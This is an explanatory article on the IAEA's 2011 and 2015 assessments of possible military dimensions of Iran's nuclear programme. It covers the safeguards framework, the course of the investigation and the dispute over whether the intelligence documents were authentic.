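# IAEA assessments of possible military dimensions of Iran's nuclear programme, 2011 to 2015

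## Background: the IAEA's mandate, Iran's record and the investigation up to 2015

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), based in Vienna, promotes the civilian use of nuclear energy and verifies that states do not use it to make weapons. From 2002, it had a growing list of questions about whether Iran had worked on a nuclear weapon, and it came to call these the "possible military dimensions" of Iran's nuclear programme. In November 2011, it set out the information it had in an annex to one of its regular reports on Iran (the 2011 Annex). It reassessed the same issues in a Final Assessment in December 2015, and its governing board closed the matter that month without ruling on whether Iran had broken its obligations. Iran denied throughout that it had tried to develop a weapon.

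### What Iran had promised

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, requires its parties without nuclear weapons not to make or acquire them, and to conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. *Legal Framework for IAEA Safeguards* (Rockwood 2013) explains that the obligation to accept inspections comes from the safeguards agreement, which is a treaty in its own right. Joining the IAEA does not by itself create that obligation.

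Iran's safeguards agreement entered into force on 15 May 1974. Such an agreement requires a state to give the IAEA an initial report of all its nuclear material, list every nuclear facility, including those under construction, and provide design information for each. The IAEA then checks the material against the report and the facilities against the design information. A supplementary rule, modified Code 3.1, requires the state to notify the IAEA of a new facility as soon as it decides to build one. Iran accepted that rule in February 2003 and stopped applying it in March 2007. The IAEA maintained that Iran could not drop it unilaterally.

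IAEA safeguards cover nuclear material and the places that handle it. *Iran's Nuclear Program and the IAEA*, a November 2011 commentary by Zenko, quotes the clause that limits them: safeguards apply "for the exclusive purpose of verifying that such material is not diverted" to explosive devices. A state that tested explosives or ran computer models without using any uranium would have nothing to enter in its nuclear material reports. In September 2005 the IAEA's Director General acknowledged to the Board that the agency had only limited legal authority to look into possible weapons work. A Board resolution repeated this later that month (IAEA, 2005).

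Zenko draws the stronger conclusion that the IAEA's Statute does not authorise it to judge whether Iran's leaders had decided to pursue a weapons capability, because that is a question of intent. The clause Zenko cites is too narrow, since it covers only material and equipment that the IAEA itself supplies or supervises. Rockwood lists two further grounds for safeguards, and one of them, a request from the parties to a treaty, fits the NPT much better. But neither ground mentions a government's intentions, so Zenko's main point still holds.

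### Correct declarations and complete ones

The IAEA verifies a state's declarations mainly through material accountancy, in which inspectors compare the nuclear material they measure with the amounts declared, allowing for measurement error. They use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits.

That method has a gap, because a state can account for all the nuclear material at its declared sites while running another site in secret. After the Cold War, the discovery of a secret weapons programme in Iraq and signs of undeclared plutonium in North Korea forced the IAEA to address this gap. In February 1992 the Board affirmed that the IAEA has the right and the obligation to verify that a state's declarations are complete as well as correct.

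In 1997 the IAEA's Board approved a model for an Additional Protocol, a further agreement that gives the IAEA information about the whole fuel cycle from uranium mines to waste, short-notice access to any building on a nuclear site, and the right to take environmental samples outside declared locations. The IAEA (2021) traces the protocol directly to the discoveries of the early 1990s.

If a state has both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol in force, and the IAEA finds no sign of diversion or of undeclared activity, it can conclude that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful activities. Hiroshima for Peace uses the usual term for this, the "broader conclusion". With a safeguards agreement alone, the IAEA can draw a conclusion only about the material that the state has declared.

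Iran applied the Additional Protocol voluntarily from December 2003 to February 2006 and again from January 2016 to February 2021, so it was not applying it in 2011 or 2015. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2011), which carried the 2011 Annex, shows the effect. Inspectors verified that one pilot plant at Natanz had produced 73.7 kg of uranium hexafluoride enriched up to 20%, and concluded that the plant had operated as Iran declared. But the IAEA wrote that it could not give credible assurance that Iran had no undeclared material or activities, and so could not conclude that all nuclear material in Iran was in peaceful use.

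### Who investigates and who decides

The IAEA Secretariat, the professional staff under the Director General, gathers and assesses information but cannot impose anything on a state. Yukiya Amano was Director General throughout the period from 2011 to 2015. Rockwood remarks that an inspector's findings are unlikely to show a clear violation. More often they raise doubts, and the Secretariat then has both the right and the duty to ask the state for explanations, documents and access. If the doubts persist, the Director General can report to the Board that some action by the state is "essential and urgent".

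The Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, takes the decisions. It can require a state to carry out an essential and urgent action without delay. If it concludes that the IAEA cannot verify that there has been no diversion, it may report the state to the United Nations Security Council and General Assembly and suspend its privileges as a member. A formal finding that a state has breached its safeguards agreement is called a finding of non-compliance. Rockwood gives examples (material missing or present without explanation, false records, refusal of access, tampering with seals) but adds that the term has no formal definition, which leaves the Board, as a body of governments, wide discretion. The Board has reported several states to the Security Council for non-compliance, including Iraq, North Korea and Iran. It also reported Romania and Libya, but only for information.

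Between 2006 and 2010 the UN Security Council adopted six resolutions on Iran under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, and affirmed that the steps required by the IAEA's Board of Governors were binding on Iran. Resolution 1929, of June 2010, reaffirmed Iran's duty to cooperate on the possible military dimensions, including by giving the IAEA access without delay to all the sites, equipment, persons and documents it asked for. By 2011 these resolutions gave the IAEA a much broader basis for pressing questions about weapons work than the safeguards agreement did.

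### The parts of an implosion device and the 12 areas

An implosion device has a core of fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Conventional explosives around the core compress it until it can sustain a chain reaction. The device needs detonators that fire together, a means of setting off the explosives evenly, and a source of neutrons to start the chain reaction. A usable weapon also needs a delivery vehicle, such as a missile, and a system that keeps the device safe until it reaches the target and then fires it. The Secretariat concentrated on a uranium device because it saw no sign that Iran was considering extracting plutonium from spent reactor fuel.

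The 2011 Annex follows this list of parts fairly closely, with the organisation, the purchasing and the uranium supply in front.

| Area in the 2011 Annex | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| 1. Programme management structure | An organisation able to run weapon-related work |
| 2. Procurement activities | Purchases and attempted purchases of useful equipment, materials and training |
| 3. Nuclear material acquisition | A supply of uranium outside the declared programme |
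| 4. Nuclear components for an explosive device | Preparations for making the metal parts of a core |
| 5. Detonator development | Safe, fast-acting detonators and the equipment to fire them |
| 6. Initiation of high explosives and associated experiments | A system for setting off an explosive charge evenly |
| 7. Hydrodynamic experiments | Explosive tests, often with substitute materials, of whether a design would work |
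| 8. Modelling and calculations | Computer studies of how a device would behave |
| 9. Neutron initiator | The neutron source |
| 10. Conducting a test | Preparations for a nuclear test explosion |
| 11. Integration into a missile delivery vehicle | Engineering studies for fitting a new payload into Iran's Shahab 3 missile |
| 12. Fuzing, arming and firing system | The system that would make the payload explode above a target or on impact |

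Some of these activities have civilian uses and others, in the IAEA's view, are specific to nuclear weapons. According to information from member states, Iran ran most of the work under a programme called the AMAD Plan, which senior officials halted in late 2003.

### From undeclared uranium to a finding of non-compliance, 2002 to 2006

In 2002 open sources revealed that Iran was building a large underground plant at Natanz and a heavy water plant at Arak, and the IAEA began asking whether Iran had other activities it had not reported. During 2003 and 2004 the agency confirmed that Iran had used undeclared nuclear material in experiments going back to the late 1970s and early 1980s. The experiments took place at undeclared locations and covered uranium conversion, enrichment, fuel fabrication, irradiation and plutonium separation.

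In October 2003 Iran announced a policy of full disclosure. It opened sites, made people available for interview and signed the Additional Protocol that December. Over the next two years Iran admitted that entities linked to the Ministry of Defence had taken part in the undeclared work. It also admitted dealing with intermediaries of a clandestine nuclear supply network in 1987 and again in the early 1990s, and receiving from the network a 15-page document on making uranium metal, including shaped components. Iran said it had never requested the document. In 2005 the IAEA also learned of the alleged studies documentation, over a thousand pages, supplied by a member state, on apparent weapon-related work.

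On 24 September 2005 the Board found Iran in non-compliance in resolution GOV/2005/77, adopted by 22 votes to 1 with 12 abstentions. According to leaked reports, Venezuela opposed the resolution and Russia and China abstained. The Board also found that Iran's history of concealment raised questions within the competence of the Security Council, but it put off deciding when to report the case to the Council. Four days later the Iranian Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2005) rejected the resolution as the product of pressure from certain powers, and cited the divided vote as proof that there was no international consensus.

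The Board based that finding on Iran's failures to report nuclear material and declare facilities, which the Director General had detailed in November 2003. It did not find that Iran had worked on a weapon, and in the same resolution it acknowledged good progress in correcting the breaches.

On 4 February 2006 the Board asked the Director General to send the whole file on Iran to the Security Council, and the United Nations (2006) circulated the covering letter to the Council's members. That month Iran told the IAEA that it would no longer apply the Additional Protocol.

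### The work plan and the decision to publish, 2007 to 2011

In August 2007 Iran and the IAEA agreed on a "work plan" for settling the open questions one by one. By February 2008 the IAEA had declared six items closed, completed or no longer outstanding. The remaining issues were the alleged studies documentation and several matters that had come up during the process, including the uranium metal document and the purchasing and research of institutes with military ties.

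Between February and May 2008 the Secretariat showed Iran part of its information and asked for an explanation. Iran replied in May with a 117-page assessment, in which it confirmed some of the names of people, places and organisations, focused on faults of form and format, and dismissed the allegations as based on forged documents and fabricated data. After August 2008 Iran did not engage substantively with the IAEA on the subject.

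Iran and the IAEA disagreed about what the work plan had settled. In May 2011 Fereydoun Abbasi, head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, offered to receive questions once the IAEA had declared the work plan fully implemented and agreed to apply safeguards in Iran in a routine manner. Amano answered that the agency could do neither while concerns about military dimensions remained. Meanwhile the Secretariat continued to receive information from member states and gather its own, but most member states had not seen the details. On 12 September 2011 Amano told the Board that he planned to set out the basis for the agency's concerns in greater detail, so that every member state would be fully informed. At the end of October Abbasi suggested that the IAEA's head of safeguards visit Iran "to remove ambiguities, if any". Amano was willing, but wanted the visit to be used to discuss the issues that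 the coming report would identify.

The report went to the Board and the Security Council on 8 November 2011. It was restricted, and only the Board could authorise its release (IAEA, 2011). It leaked, as Zenko noted at the time, and the Board lifted the restriction on 18 November.

### Two years of talks without result, 2011 to 2013

The Board released the report and adopted a resolution on it the same day. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2011), a briefing from an organisation that follows the Council's work, describes the resolution as a compromise between Western states on one side and Russia and China on the other. Only Cuba and Ecuador voted against it, and Indonesia abstained. The Board called it essential for Iran and the IAEA to intensify their dialogue.

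Between January 2012 and May 2013, the IAEA and Iran held ten rounds of talks in Vienna and Tehran, to little effect. The talks aimed only to produce a document setting out a "structured approach", an agreed procedure for working through the questions. The IAEA (2012) reported in August 2012 that important differences remained and that the two sides could not agree on the text. Iran was also refusing the Secretariat's request for access to a building at the Parchin military complex.

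The Board returned to the matter on 13 September 2012 with a resolution, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement* (2012), in which it decided that Iran's cooperation was "essential and urgent" to restore international confidence. The phrase comes from the safeguards agreements, where it describes action the IAEA needs to verify that a state has not diverted nuclear material. The Board applied it to the looser aim of restoring confidence. VOA, the US government's broadcaster, reported 31 votes in favour, including those of Russia and China. Cuba voted against, and Egypt, Ecuador and Tunisia abstained.

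More meetings followed, the first within days, according to the IAEA (2012). In October 2013 both sides accepted that the negotiations were deadlocked and that they needed a new approach.

### The Framework for Cooperation, 2013 to 2015

The new approach was to stop negotiating a master plan and begin with small practical steps. On 11 November 2013 Amano and Ali Akbar Salehi, who by then headed Iran's atomic energy organisation, signed the document in Tehran that the IAEA published as the IAEA's *Joint Statement on a Framework for Cooperation* (2013). Iran undertook six measures within three months:

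- information about the Gchine uranium mine, and managed access to it (access under restrictions that protect secrets);
- the same for its heavy water production plant;
- information on all new research reactors;
- information on 16 sites for future nuclear power plants;
- clarification of an announcement about additional enrichment plants;
- further clarification of another announcement, about laser enrichment technology.

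Arms Control Law's *The Iran-IAEA Joint Statement on a Framework for Cooperation* (2013) judged the arrangement less detailed than the 2007 work plan, perhaps because the parties meant it only as a first step. Iran and the IAEA agreed on seven more measures in February 2014, and the IAEA (2014) announced another five on 20 May, which brought the total to 18.

Few of the 18 measures directly addressed the 2011 Annex. According to the IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015), 15 concerned Iran's declared programme, and Iran carried out all of those before the end of 2014. The other three dealt with possible military dimensions. By July 2015 Iran had implemented one of them, on detonators, and had held technical discussions on the other two. At that pace, working through the 12 areas would have taken many years.

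### The Road-map, July to December 2015

The pace of the investigation changed on 14 July 2015, when Amano and Salehi signed a Road-map that set an end-of-year deadline for resolving all the outstanding issues. The IAEA's *August 2015 Board Report* (2015) lists the Road-map alongside the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), the nuclear deal that Iran and six powers agreed the same day. On 20 July the Security Council reaffirmed in resolution 2231 that Iran must cooperate fully with the IAEA on the outstanding issues.

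The Road-map is a page long and consists mostly of dates. Two separate arrangements supplemented it, one on the issues in the 2011 Annex and one on Parchin. Iran had to submit written explanations and related documents by 15 August, and did so on that day. The IAEA had until 15 September to review them and ask about anything ambiguous, and it sent its questions on 8 September. The questions followed the 12 areas in order. For each area, the Secretariat listed the indicators from the 2011 Annex (signs that a process needed for a weapon exists or is under development), reviewed what it had learned since, and asked its questions.

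Technical experts met in Iran from mid-September to mid-October, while IAEA staff carried out verification work at several locations. Amano visited Parchin on 20 September. The Road-map required all these activities to finish by 15 October, which left two months for the assessment and a final technical meeting, held in Vienna on 24 November. The Director General's report to the Board was due by 15 December "for action by the Board". Amano issued it on 2 December.

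The exchange took two months, from Iran's written answers to the last visit. The IAEA recorded that both sides had carried out every activity on schedule and that the process had led to more substantive engagement with Iran.

### The conclusions of 2011 and 2015

These are the main conclusions that the IAEA reached in November 2011, next to those that the IAEA reached in December 2015.

| | November 2011 | December 2015 |
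|---|---|---|
| Weapon-related activity | The information is "overall, credible" and indicates that Iran carried out activities relevant to the development of a nuclear explosive device | A range of activities relevant to the development of a nuclear explosive device took place in Iran |
| Before the end of 2003 | The activities took place under a structured programme | The activities took place as a coordinated effort |
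| After 2003 | Some activities may still be ongoing | Some activities took place, but not as part of a coordinated effort; no credible indications of any after 2009 |
| How far the work went | No overall judgement; the information indicates work on an indigenous weapon design, including the testing of components | Not beyond feasibility and scientific studies, and the acquisition of certain relevant technical competences and capabilities |
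| Nuclear material | No diversion of declared material at declared sites; no credible assurance about the absence of undeclared material and activities | No credible sign that Iran had diverted nuclear material for the suspected weapon-related work |

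## Documents from governments, and how the IAEA judged them credible

Much of the information in the 2011 Annex came from governments. The largest single part of it was the alleged studies documentation, which the IAEA described as letters, reports, presentation slides, videos and engineering drawings. The IAEA did not name the supplier, but Iran's ambassador to the agency, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, told the Board in June 2008 that all but one of the documents had come from the United States, according to Iran Watch's *U.S. Ignores Outcome of IAEA Technical Examination of its Allegations* (2008).

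How the United States got the documents remains unclear. *The IAEA Report on Iran's Nuclear Program* (Sahimi, 2011) gives the usual story, in which someone stole a laptop in 2004, took it to Turkey and passed it to Western intelligence agencies. The press therefore called them the "laptop documents", although the investigative journalist Gareth Porter notes that some were on paper. In July 2005 Robert Joseph, a US undersecretary of state, presented the material to senior IAEA officials in Vienna and drew their attention above all to the drawings of a missile warhead.

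### What the documents described

The 2011 Annex's account begins before the period that the documents cover. According to member states, Iran started buying nuclear equipment covertly in the late 1980s and then ran an undeclared programme through a Physics Research Centre at Lavisan-Shian in Tehran, under the Ministry of Defence. Iran confirms that it set up the centre in 1989, but says the centre was for defence against nuclear attacks and accidents and that the work stopped in 1998. Iran cleared the whole site in late 2003 and early 2004, saying it did so to return the land to the municipality.

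The same states reported that Iran had brought this work together under the AMAD Plan by the late 1990s or early 2000s. Mohsen Fakhrizadeh was its executive officer, and an "Orchid Office", perhaps named after a street in Tehran, ran its daily affairs. Most of the activity seems to have taken place in 2002 and 2003. The IAEA took most of the details from the alleged studies documentation, which covers a uranium project, high explosives (including detonators) and the nose section of the Shahab 3 missile.

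The uranium project concerned "green salt", or uranium tetrafluoride. A state can turn this compound into uranium metal or into the gas that enrichment plants use. The work appears in the documents as Project 5.13, part of a larger Project 5. The IAEA understood Project 5 as an attempt to obtain uranium for a secret enrichment plant, whose product would be made into metal for a new warhead.

Project 111 was the warhead study. According to the documents, six engineering groups examined how to fit a new spherical payload into the existing payload chamber of the Shahab 3. They modelled at least 14 successive versions of the chamber on a computer to see whether it would survive launch and flight. They also had workshops make prototype parts and considered stress-testing them. Related work dealt with the payload's firing system.

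The case depended heavily on the connection between the two projects. Without it, the IAEA had a sketch of a chemical process and a study of a missile, and a state could have ordinary reasons for either. In May 2008 the agency could not yet show Iran that the projects were connected, but it later saw documents that, in its view, established the connection.

Member states attributed the late 2003 halt to worries about security in Iraq and neighbouring countries. Work stopped "rather abruptly", but staff stayed on to write up what their projects had achieved. Afterwards Iran cleaned or disposed of equipment and workplaces, so that little remained to show what the work had been.

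The IAEA said it knew less about the years that followed. It had information that some of the activities had resumed and that Fakhrizadeh still played the main organising role, first in a successor body under the Ministry of Defence and from mid-2008 as head of Malek Ashtar University of Technology in Tehran. Only one member state reported that he had moved in February 2011 to lead a new Organization of Defensive Innovation and Research.

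### Other governments, and people the IAEA could question

More than ten member states gave the IAEA further information, including records of purchases and payments, details of foreign travel by people said to have taken part, and documents on health and safety arrangements and on ways of making explosive components. The IAEA wrote that this material "reinforces and tends to corroborate" the alleged studies documentation and also covered activities well beyond the three areas.

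The agency added information it gathered itself, such as scientific articles, satellite images and inspection results. In 2007 a member of the clandestine supply network told the IAEA that Iran had received design information for a nuclear explosive. The agency also met a foreign explosives expert who had worked in Iran from about 1996 to about 2002.

Interviews have an advantage over scanned pages because the interviewer can ask follow-up questions and compare the answers with other information. But a member of a smuggling network may have reasons to exaggerate or shift blame. The IAEA interviewed a member of the network in 2007, but in 2015 it reported no sign of Iranian activities it could trace directly to weapon design information from the network.

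### The credibility test

Section B of the 2011 Annex explains why the IAEA judged its information credible. The agency first considered the documents themselves and found them technically complex and interconnected, with research, development and testing that progressed over time. They also contained the kind of everyday correspondence that a formal programme produces. This makes forgery harder, because each additional letter or drawing has to agree with the others on names, dates and measurements.

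IAEA staff then met the supplying state several times. They asked it to clarify the information, questioned it about the forensic work it had done on the documents, and tried to learn more about the underlying sources. The IAEA did not publish the answers or report any forensic tests of its own, so outsiders have only its statement that it asked about the forensic work.

The agency then compared the documents with information from other states, its own research and interviews. It looked for agreement on technical content, the people and organisations involved, and dates. For example, a member state had described an explosive system whose dimensions matched the payload dimensions that, according to the alleged studies documentation, the Project 111 engineers had received.

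The IAEA also took into account that Iran had acknowledged some of the people, places and organisations in the documents. This is weaker support than it may appear, since a competent forger would use real names. The IAEA also held Iran's answers against it because they were slow, often imprecise or incomplete, and sometimes contradictory. Together with the clearing of Lavisan-Shian and Iran's habit of admitting to nuclear sites only late, these answers had increased the agency's concerns. But they are ambiguous evidence, because a government that wanted to protect its conventional missile work would also have answered badly.

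The IAEA concluded from all this, and from its general knowledge of Iran's nuclear history, that the information was "overall, credible". "Credible" means that the information deserves belief, which is a weaker claim than saying that the IAEA had authenticated the documents or established the events in them. Olli Heinonen, who led the IAEA's safeguards department from 2005 to 2010, confirmed to Porter that he did not claim the documents were genuine. "Overall" applies the judgement to the information as a whole, so it could stand even if individual items proved unreliable. Before the 2015 exchange with Iran, for example, the IAEA decided that one of its indicators about neutron sources was weaker than it had thought.

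The agency had been moving towards this wording for some time. In May 2008 it wrote only that the information appeared to come from multiple sources and to be generally consistent. By February 2010 it called the information "broadly consistent and credible". Porter links the firmer language to ElBaradei's departure as Director General in November 2009. New information also arrived during those years, so the change of leadership may not be the whole explanation.

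### How much agreement between sources is worth

The credibility test relied most on agreement between sources that the IAEA called independent, so it mattered whether those sources were in fact independent.

Suppose someone thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and then receives a report that is four times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds rise from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 80%. A second report of the same quality, from an unconnected source, multiplies the odds by four again, to 16:1, or 94%. But if both reports come from the same informant or document, the second would have appeared whenever the first did. It therefore adds nothing, and the probability stays at 80%, even after ten such reports.

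Usually the recipient does not know which of these cases applies. Suppose each report has an 80% chance of appearing if the claim is true and a 20% chance if it is false, and there is an even chance that the two share an origin. If the claim is true, the probability that both appear is 72%, the average of 64% (separate origins) and 80% (one origin). If it is false, the probability is 12%, the average of 4% and 20%. That gives odds of 6:1 that the claim is true, or 86%. The even chance of a common origin removes more than half of what the second report would have added if the origins were known to be separate.

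Nobody outside the IAEA can count the independent sources behind the 2011 Annex, because the agency did not name the states that supplied information or say how each had obtained it. Sahimi complained about this when the report came out. Governments share intelligence with their allies and do not always say where it began, so the "more than ten member states" could have supplied ten separate discoveries or a few that had circulated among them. The Secretariat was in a better position because it knew who had supplied what, but it still depended on how much each state chose to tell it about the origin.

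One government can also have two independent sources. In November 2007 the US intelligence agencies concluded that Iran had halted a covert weapons programme in late 2003. Porter reports that their new evidence included intercepted conversations from 2007, in which an Iranian officer complained that the work had stopped and officials argued over whether it would ever resume. If so, the United States had evidence of the halt that did not come from the laptop. The officer's complaint more naturally refers to work that someone had been doing, though Porter suggests that the officials may only have been recalling the end of a debate about whether to build a weapon.

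Some of the IAEA's evidence was clearly independent of any foreign intelligence service: Iran's own admissions, inspection results and commercial satellite images. In the areas that the alleged studies documentation covers, most of this evidence established that people, organisations and places existed, but it provided much less information about what they had been doing.

### Iran's reply

Iran's 117-page reply of May 2008 concentrated on form and format, and Soltanieh's speech the following month gives an idea of the objections. He said that the IAEA had shown Iran only 86 pages, as slides on a screen, and that Iranian experts had taken notes on them over three days. He also said that no page carried a classification marking, that the few that looked like letters did not follow the Ministry of Defence's format, and that the only link to Iran was that some of the material contained Persian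 words.

Iran also said that it could not prove the documents false without copies, as the IAEA (2008) recorded in September 2008. This was a fair complaint, because the Secretariat was asking Iran to account for documents that it could not let Iran examine properly. ElBaradei conceded in June 2008, in *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the IAEA Board*, that the agency had received much of the information only in electronic form and had no authority to give Iran copies.

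In a September 2009 letter quoted in The Financial Express' *Iran dismisses bomb studies intelligence as forged*, Soltanieh wrote that the United States had never handed over original documents and that the issue was "closed". The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group under the former inspector David Albright, rejected that argument when Iran repeated it later. The institute said that the 2007 work plan obviously covered the alleged studies and that Iran had not settled the IAEA's questions by calling them baseless.

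Iran had argued that electronic files are easy to fabricate and manipulate. The IAEA replied in the 2011 Annex, in the passage on Project 111, that the documentation was so extensive and complex that it was "not likely" to be the result of forgery or fabrication. The agency had studied the reports of the six engineering groups at length and found them consistent with one another and with its other information on the project. This is a good argument against someone having invented the whole collection, but a weaker one against someone having added a few false pages to a genuine collection, a possibility that later became part of the dispute.

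### The case for forgery

In an essay published before the 2011 Annex, Porter argued in detail that the documents were forged. The essay concludes that they "cannot possibly be authentic" and that Israel, which had the motive and the means, was behind them.

Porter's most concrete argument concerns the shape of the warhead. The drawings show the Shahab 3 with its original cone-shaped warhead, but in August 2004 Iran tested a missile with a different, more aerodynamic one. The missile specialist Michael Elleman told Porter that Iran had introduced the new design two to five years before that test, so in 2002 at the latest. The earliest warhead documents date from March 2003. Porter argues that a secret programme would have had little reason to redesign a warhead that the military was already replacing, and that a forger would have drawn the old one because outsiders could not have known about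 the new shape before the test.

Heinonen offered Porter two explanations: the group had worked for Fakhrizadeh, not for the missile programme, and it may have received its orders before the military decided to change the design. Porter answered the first by pointing to a letter in the collection in which Fakhrizadeh asks an Iranian missile manufacturer for data, so the two bodies were evidently in contact.

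The objection has some force but is far from proof. Porter also reports that Iran declared the Shahab 3 operational in July 2003. Engineers who wanted to study a new payload could reasonably have started with the missile Iran already had while its successor was still in development. A manufacturer can also supply data on one missile without revealing its plans for the next.

The green salt project was odd in other ways. Iran's civilian atomic energy organisation had already chosen a Chinese process for converting uranium and begun building a plant at Esfahan in 1999, but the documents named a small firm, Kimia Maadan, whose core staff had experience only with uranium ore. Iranian officials found technical mistakes in the process diagram as soon as they saw it, and Heinonen acknowledged "technical inconsistencies" in February 2008. Albright told Porter that people who had read the documents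 did not know what to make of them, and asked why so many parts of a weapons programme were missing.

In 2015 the IAEA agreed with Iran that the process was of poor quality, assessing it as technically flawed and worse than what Iran already had in its declared programme. But a small firm without enough expertise is about as likely to make mistakes as a careless forger, so the flaws give little indication of which was responsible. A secret programme would also have had a reason to duplicate the Esfahan plant, since inspectors monitored the uranium there. If someone stole the collection, the missing parts could be those the thief was unable to get.

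The dispute over one letter is harder to settle. In May 2003 an engineering firm wrote to Kimia Maadan about the delivery of an industrial control system. The copy a government gave the IAEA had handwritten notes mentioning people connected with the warhead project. Iran produced a copy from the company's files that had no notes. Porter (2009), in *IAEA Conceals Evidence Iran Documents Were Forged*, reports that the IAEA took Iran's copy as support because it showed "a direct link between the relevant documentation and Iran".

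Iran's copy showed that whoever assembled the collection had obtained at least one real Iranian business letter. Only the notes connected the letter with a warhead, and Iran's copy did not confirm them. An unnamed senior IAEA official suggested to Porter that Iran had whited out the notes, or that the sender had kept a second original that someone had written on. The agency could have asked the firm, but the official gave Porter no sign that it had.

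The same official confirmed that the documents lacked security markings, but called this "not a killer argument" and thought the governments that supplied them might have removed the markings. As of September 2009 the IAEA had apparently not asked those governments. Porter contrasts this with the agency's handling of documents about an alleged Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger. In 2003 the IAEA exposed those as forgeries by comparing their form, format, contents and signatures with genuine correspondence. When Iran raised the same kind of objection in 2008, the agency treated it as a way of avoiding the substance. This is the sceptics' strongest point against the IAEA's method, though it does not show that the documents are false.

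Porter also objects that the agency reversed the burden of proof by asking Iran to rule out that the missile studies were for a nuclear payload. The IAEA is entitled to ask a state for explanations when it has doubts, and it was not conducting a criminal trial. But Iran denied that the studies had taken place at all, which made the request hard to meet.

### Doubts inside the agency, and doubts about the later years

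ElBaradei was unconvinced that the American documents were genuine. "No one knew if any of this was real," he wrote in a 2011 memoir, according to IPS, a news agency. Albright told Porter in 2008 that the Director General's office considered them forgeries. In public, however, ElBaradei told the Board that year that the alleged studies "remain a matter of serious concern". These positions are compatible, because an inspector has to pursue a document that describes work on a nuclear warhead if it has even a moderate chance of being genuine.

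Robert Kelley, a nuclear engineer and former IAEA director who had worked on inspections in Iraq, sorted the evidence by date in an article that the Stockholm research institute SIPRI republished. He accepted that Iran had once had a weapons programme, but asked whether Iran had restarted it. He counted only three items in the 2011 Annex dated after 2003. Two concerned modelling studies and scaled-down explosive experiments, and he could not evaluate them because the IAEA attributed them only to "two Member States".

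The third was an alleged four-year programme, from about 2006, to validate a neutron source. In 2009 the IAEA had received a two-page document describing the same work, which IPS reports came directly from Israel. ElBaradei rejected the document. It had no chain of custody, clear source, date or markings, and its stylistic errors suggested that the writer was not a native Farsi speaker. Kelley did not know whether the 2011 Annex relied on this document, but said Amano should have mentioned the earlier doubts and explained any new reason for dismissing them.

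Kelley had seen a similar case in 1995, when the IAEA received documents suggesting that Iraq had resumed its nuclear weapons programme. The agency established that they were elaborate forgeries and confirmed through inspections that Iraq had not resumed the programme. Kelley went further in a later interview, in Truthout's *Former Weapons Inspector in Iraq Questions Claims That Iran Hiding Nuclear Tests*, saying that the Iranian material "looks like the same pattern of forgeries". The resemblance is a good reason for caution, but it cannot show that any particular Iranian document is false.

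The defenders were also more certain about the earlier period. Slavin (2011), reporting on the day of the 2011 Annex, found its account of the years before 2003 substantial and its sources for later work thin. Albright told her that Iran's halt to the structured programme showed that pressure had worked. The exception was Heinonen (2011), who wrote in *Building on the Opportunity of the IAEA Report on Iran* that, according to the report, Iran's military-related nuclear activities "probably continue today", although the IAEA had written only that some "may still be ongoing".

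By late 2011 Kelley and Albright, who disagreed about much else, both thought that Iran had worked on a weapon before 2004. But Kelley based this largely on Iran's secret enrichment plant and its plutonium-producing reactor, not on the laptop, so their agreement does little to authenticate the documents.

### The payload table

The drawings of the warhead did not label the payload "nuclear", so even if they were genuine, the IAEA had to infer what the payload was. It did so with experts from member states that had not supplied the information, and presented the result to member states in February 2008. The 2011 Annex reproduces that result as Attachment 2.

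The table lists six possible payloads: biological, chemical, high explosive, electromagnetic pulse device, satellite and nuclear. The experts rated how well each payload fitted features they had found in the documents, using the ratings "likely", "possible", "unlikely" and "impossible". These features include the payload's weight and size, a source of high voltage, more than one detonator, the ability to explode in the air, no means of releasing the contents, and a deep shaft in a sketch of a test site. The last row is for the package as a whole.

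The IAEA reasoned by elimination. A chemical warhead, for instance, might well explode in the air, but it has to disperse its contents. A satellite has to leave the missile and normally needs an antenna. A combination of features can rule out many payloads even if each feature proves little on its own. The IAEA concluded that it could exclude every non-nuclear payload that might also be expected to explode in the air.

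This also resolves an apparent contradiction in the 2011 Annex, where the IAEA conceded that the activities of Project 111 "may be relevant to the development of a non-nuclear payload". Any new warhead needs modelling and stress tests, so this is true of these types of activity in general, but the table deals with the features of this particular payload.

Every feature in the table came from the documents, so the table shows what the payload would be if they were genuine but cannot help to show that they were. A forger who wanted to suggest a nuclear warhead would have included the features that point to one. Suppose the experts were 95% sure that the payload was nuclear if the documents were genuine, and the documents had an 80% chance of being genuine. The table would then support a figure of 76% (0.95 × 0.8) for a nuclear payload, and no improvement in the engineering analysis could raise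 that figure above 80%. A single false sheet could also affect the conclusion if it was the one with the shaft.

At a meeting in Tehran in May 2008, Iran agreed that the information about Project 111, if true, would amount to a programme to develop a nuclear weapon. It disputed only whether the information was authentic.

### What 2015 added

The 2011 Annex relied almost wholly on documents and reports from governments for four of its 12 areas: the programme's structure, preparations for a nuclear test, the fitting of a payload into a missile, and the firing system. The Road-map was the first real chance in seven years to get information on these areas from Iran itself.

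The exchange with Iran produced the most information on organisational structure. In its written answers of August 2015, Iran denied that it had ever had a coordinated programme to develop a nuclear explosive, and specifically that the AMAD Plan and the Orchid Office had existed as parts of one. But it confirmed "a significant proportion" of the IAEA's information about the organisations. The agency then assessed that before the end of 2003 Iran had an organisational structure "suitable for the coordination" of weapon-related activities. The wording is careful because Iran could confirm that offices existed, and who answered to whom, while still denying what they were for. The IAEA's overall conclusion that there had been a coordinated effort went further than Iran's admissions and drew on evidence from the other areas.

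The IAEA was able to check some of the information on missile integration in person. The alleged studies documentation named three workshops that had supposedly made parts for Project 111, and Iran had earlier refused to let inspectors visit them. On 30 September 2015, Iran showed the IAEA a short video of each. Iran said it had filmed two from the inside and the third, which had gone out of business, from the street. On 15 October, inspectors visited the two that were still operating. The agency verified that these were the workshops named in the documents and that their features and capabilities matched the descriptions.

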